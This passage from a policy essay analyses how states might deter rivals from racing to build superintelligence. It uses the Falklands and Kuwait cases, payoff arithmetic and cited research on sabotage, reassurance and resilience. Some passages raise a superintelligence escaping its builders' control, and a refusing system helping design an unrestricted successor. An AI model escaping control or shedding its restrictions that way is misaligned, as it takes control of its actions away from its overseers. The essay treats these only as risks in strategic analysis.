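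AI developers are already in a somewhat similar position. Rendall and colleagues think AI may already be starting to improve AI through the work that coding systems do for AI companies. The longer governments wait to set a limit, the more they will be asking companies to give up something they already do, which would be compellence rather than deterrence.

Punishment could add to the loss. In the RAND collection, Miles Brundage suggests tariffs, financial restrictions, visa bans and even trade embargoes against states that break agreed safety standards, with force only in extreme cases. Threats of sanctions are easier to believe than threats of missile strikes, and sanctions would hurt even if the project survived. But they work slowly, and a leader who expects superintelligence within a year may not care about a sanction that takes three years to hurt.

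### If the rival finishes first

Britain could retake the Falklands after losing them, and the coalition could drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Building a superintelligence might not be reversible in the same way, because a state could copy the system to many places before anyone responded, and its engineers would still know how to build another. Mazarr argues that whichever side built one before being attacked could then block the attack. A leader who believes this has a reason to speed up when threatened, as the junta did when it heard of British ships. The threatening state therefore has to act early, on poor evidence, and Mazarr fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

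How justified this fear is depends on what the winner could do. Fearon doubts that the winner could dominate, because he thinks nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, a term he uses to include superintelligence. To escape nuclear deterrence, the winner would need either a first strike that destroyed all its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse, and the target could add decoys. If 1,000 independent steps each had a 99.9 percent chance of working, the chance that all of them would work is only about 37 percent. A rival could get around even a perfect missile defence by smuggling small bombs into the country or sending them by sea. Fearon adds that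 no intelligence could predict some things without the right information, such as the result of a general's private coin toss between two plans of attack.

He draws the political lesson from North Korea, which has a tiny economy but is quite safe from invasion because it has nuclear weapons. Before such weapons existed, the stronger side usually won a struggle between great powers. Now, he argues, each side competes by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome may win. Fearon worries less about conquest than about terrorists using AGI to make biological weapons.

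If leaders accepted this argument, G would fall because winning would bring wealth but not dominance, and S would rise because losing would be bearable. This would weaken the case for both racing and sabotage.

Rendall and colleagues object that people asking whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how people might defeat them. A threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Fearon admits that his argument would fail if AI could control the minds of leaders or generals, and he offers no considered view on AI escaping human control. He makes a strong case against the fear of a disarming strike, because nuclear states have many cheap ways to complicate one, but he can't show that no other route to domination exists. Some of the countermeasures would also be dangerous. A state that hid nuclear weapons in its rival's cities might restore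 deterrence, but it could start a war if someone found them.

Mazarr has another reason to doubt that one side could suddenly win. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, and to take years to change factories and armies. Wildeford and Delaney add that a rival could steal the finished model. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous gap in ability. If they are right, the rival might need to steal every new version to keep up.

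In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash list factors that might push states towards attacking. In a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, they compare three scenarios and judge the probability of war low in absolute terms. They find a preventive attack more likely from a state trying to keep a monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent a monopoly. This is a problem for MAIM, which depends on the state that is behind being willing to attack. It also gives that state reason to fear an attack by the leading state.

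### Promises from a state that may soon dominate

A leader who expects a rival to dominate his country even if he holds back is hard to deter. Suppose G = 30, the loss from sabotage is 30, and domination is again valued at −100. A leader certain of being dominated unless he wins gets −100 if he holds back and −130 if he races and a rival stops him. He races unless the chance of effective sabotage is above 130/160, or 81 percent. If he didn't fear domination, the threshold would be 50 percent.

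Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could reassure such a leader. They want it to promise credibly that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, and they give two reasons the promise is hard to believe. A penalty that matters to the United States today might matter little once the country is much more powerful. And the people in charge could change, or the same people could change their minds once domination was possible. The first difficulty is a version of the commitment problem between Britain and the junta in March 1982.

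Expensive gestures can't show that a government is peaceful. A peaceful government would spend heavily to avoid a preventive war, but one planning to dominate would spend at least as much, because it has more to gain from being left alone. Public promises are a little more reassuring, since breaking them damages a government's reputation, but a dominant state might no longer need a good reputation. Patell and Guest think an escrow is more likely to work. The United States would hand over assets and get them back only if it kept its word. But the deposit would have to be worth more than domination, and a state strong enough to dominate others might take it back by force.

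They also consider building AI systems that refuse to help attack other countries' sovereignty. Developers can't yet make systems refuse reliably, and a rival would have to check both that the known systems were safe and that no secret ones existed. A system that did refuse such requests might still help design a successor without the same restriction.

Still, a leader doesn't have to be certain of his safety to hold back. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt that AI can bring domination, that the United States will build such AI, or that it would use the power. Suppose he gives each of these a 50 percent chance. The chance of domination is then 12.5 percent, and the threshold for racing falls from 81 percent to about 59 percent. If an American promise of restraint halves the chance that the United States would use the power, the threshold falls to about 55 percent. In this example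 the promise lowers the threshold much less than the rival's doubts do, but the difference may be enough when a leader is undecided.

Hendrycks and Khoja are more pessimistic. They write that Russia, for example, would take no comfort from American assurances about superintelligence. That is probably true of assurances alone, since the ones Baker gave Aziz in 1989 did not end Iraq's suspicions.

Reassurance may be more effective if leaders see the race itself as dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) models the usual argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The first two rows below give one side's payoffs from the paper. The last row, added here as an illustration, subtracts 1.5 from the value of racing to account for the danger of losing control of the AI.

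| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, if racing is safe | 4 | 2 |
| Race, if racing is dangerous | 2.5 | 0.5 |

When racing is safe, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. When racing is dangerous, it should hold back if its rival does and race if its rival races. With these figures, it should hold back whenever it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Each side would then need to convince the other that it will hold back, which is easier than persuading a rival to act against its own interest. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment (AI that pursues the wrong goals) could create conditions for cooperation.

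So it matters whether each side is right about what the other is doing. Rendall and colleagues argue that China doesn't yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, at least in public, and that the story of a race comes mostly from Americans, some of them in the technology industry. China might start racing if it came to believe the story. They suggest sharing research on controlling AI, as the United States told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This assurance would be useful because the giver benefits even if the rival remains suspicious, though it wouldn't prove that the giver didn't want to dominate.

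Governments could also reward restraint. Mueller mentions joint development and technology exchanges between American and Chinese firms, and thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. Verified limits on both sides would help more than a one-sided promise, since neither would have to trust the other to stay weak. In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military systems visibly different from civilian ones, for example by requiring distinct hardware. That might ease fears about weapons, but a civilian research system could still lead to superintelligence.

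Mazarr would give up threats of sabotage. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each watches the other closely, keeps up in AI, and protects its society and data centres against attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning or slowing the race.

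Resilience conflicts directly with MAIM, which would leave data centres exposed so that each side could stop the other. Mueller says that a state can't maximise both protection and the reassurance that comes from being vulnerable. Resilience makes sense if the main danger is a war over AI, because a state that can survive an attack has less reason to panic. It does much less about a rival that is about to lose control of a superintelligence, and if that rival is resilient too, its project is harder to stop.

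### Where the comparison with 1982 and 1990 fails

The junta and Saddam commanded the forces that invaded. In the United States, however, private companies do most of the work on advanced AI, and they may keep racing for commercial reasons even if the president wants to hold back. A foreign threat has to persuade the government, which then has to restrain the companies. Patell and Guest note that foreign governments may not distinguish between the two. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, as a sign of American state power. Mueller adds that companies talk up what AGI will do because it attracts investment. A foreign government could easily mistake such claims for a national plan.

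AI also differs from territory because two states can have it at once. Britain couldn't give Argentina the Falklands and keep them, but a state can give its rival access to a medical or scientific AI system and keep using it. This makes a bargain easier, except over the military lead that each side fears the other will gain.

Britain and the United States were much stronger than the states they failed to deter, and both could win a war without risking their own cities. Neither the United States nor China could count on doing that against the other. The state trying to prevent a race may even be the weaker one, so it can't rely on the superior force that eventually reversed both invasions. But each side has far more reason to fear a war than Galtieri or Saddam had, which should make both more cautious about large attacks, though not necessarily small ones.

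Winning the race could also destroy the winner, because a superintelligence might escape the control of the state that built it. Saddam faced no such risk from Kuwait's oil fields. Suppose winning is worth 30 if the state keeps control and −300 if it doesn't, and holding back safely is worth 0. A leader who can hold back safely should refuse to race once the risk of losing control passes 30/330, or about 9 percent, even if nobody threatens him. If he is sure that a rival will dominate him unless he races, and he values that outcome at −100, he would accept a risk of up to 130/330, or about 39 percent. Hendrycks and his co-authors similarly warn that officials afraid of falling behind might tolerate a double-digit risk.

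Evidence that superintelligence is dangerous could therefore deter a leader without any threat from abroad, whereas a warning about Kuwait had to rest on such a threat. But the leader would have to believe the evidence. If he thinks he must not lose the race, he is open to the motivated error that Lebow and Stein describe, and may decide that his engineers will keep superintelligence under control.
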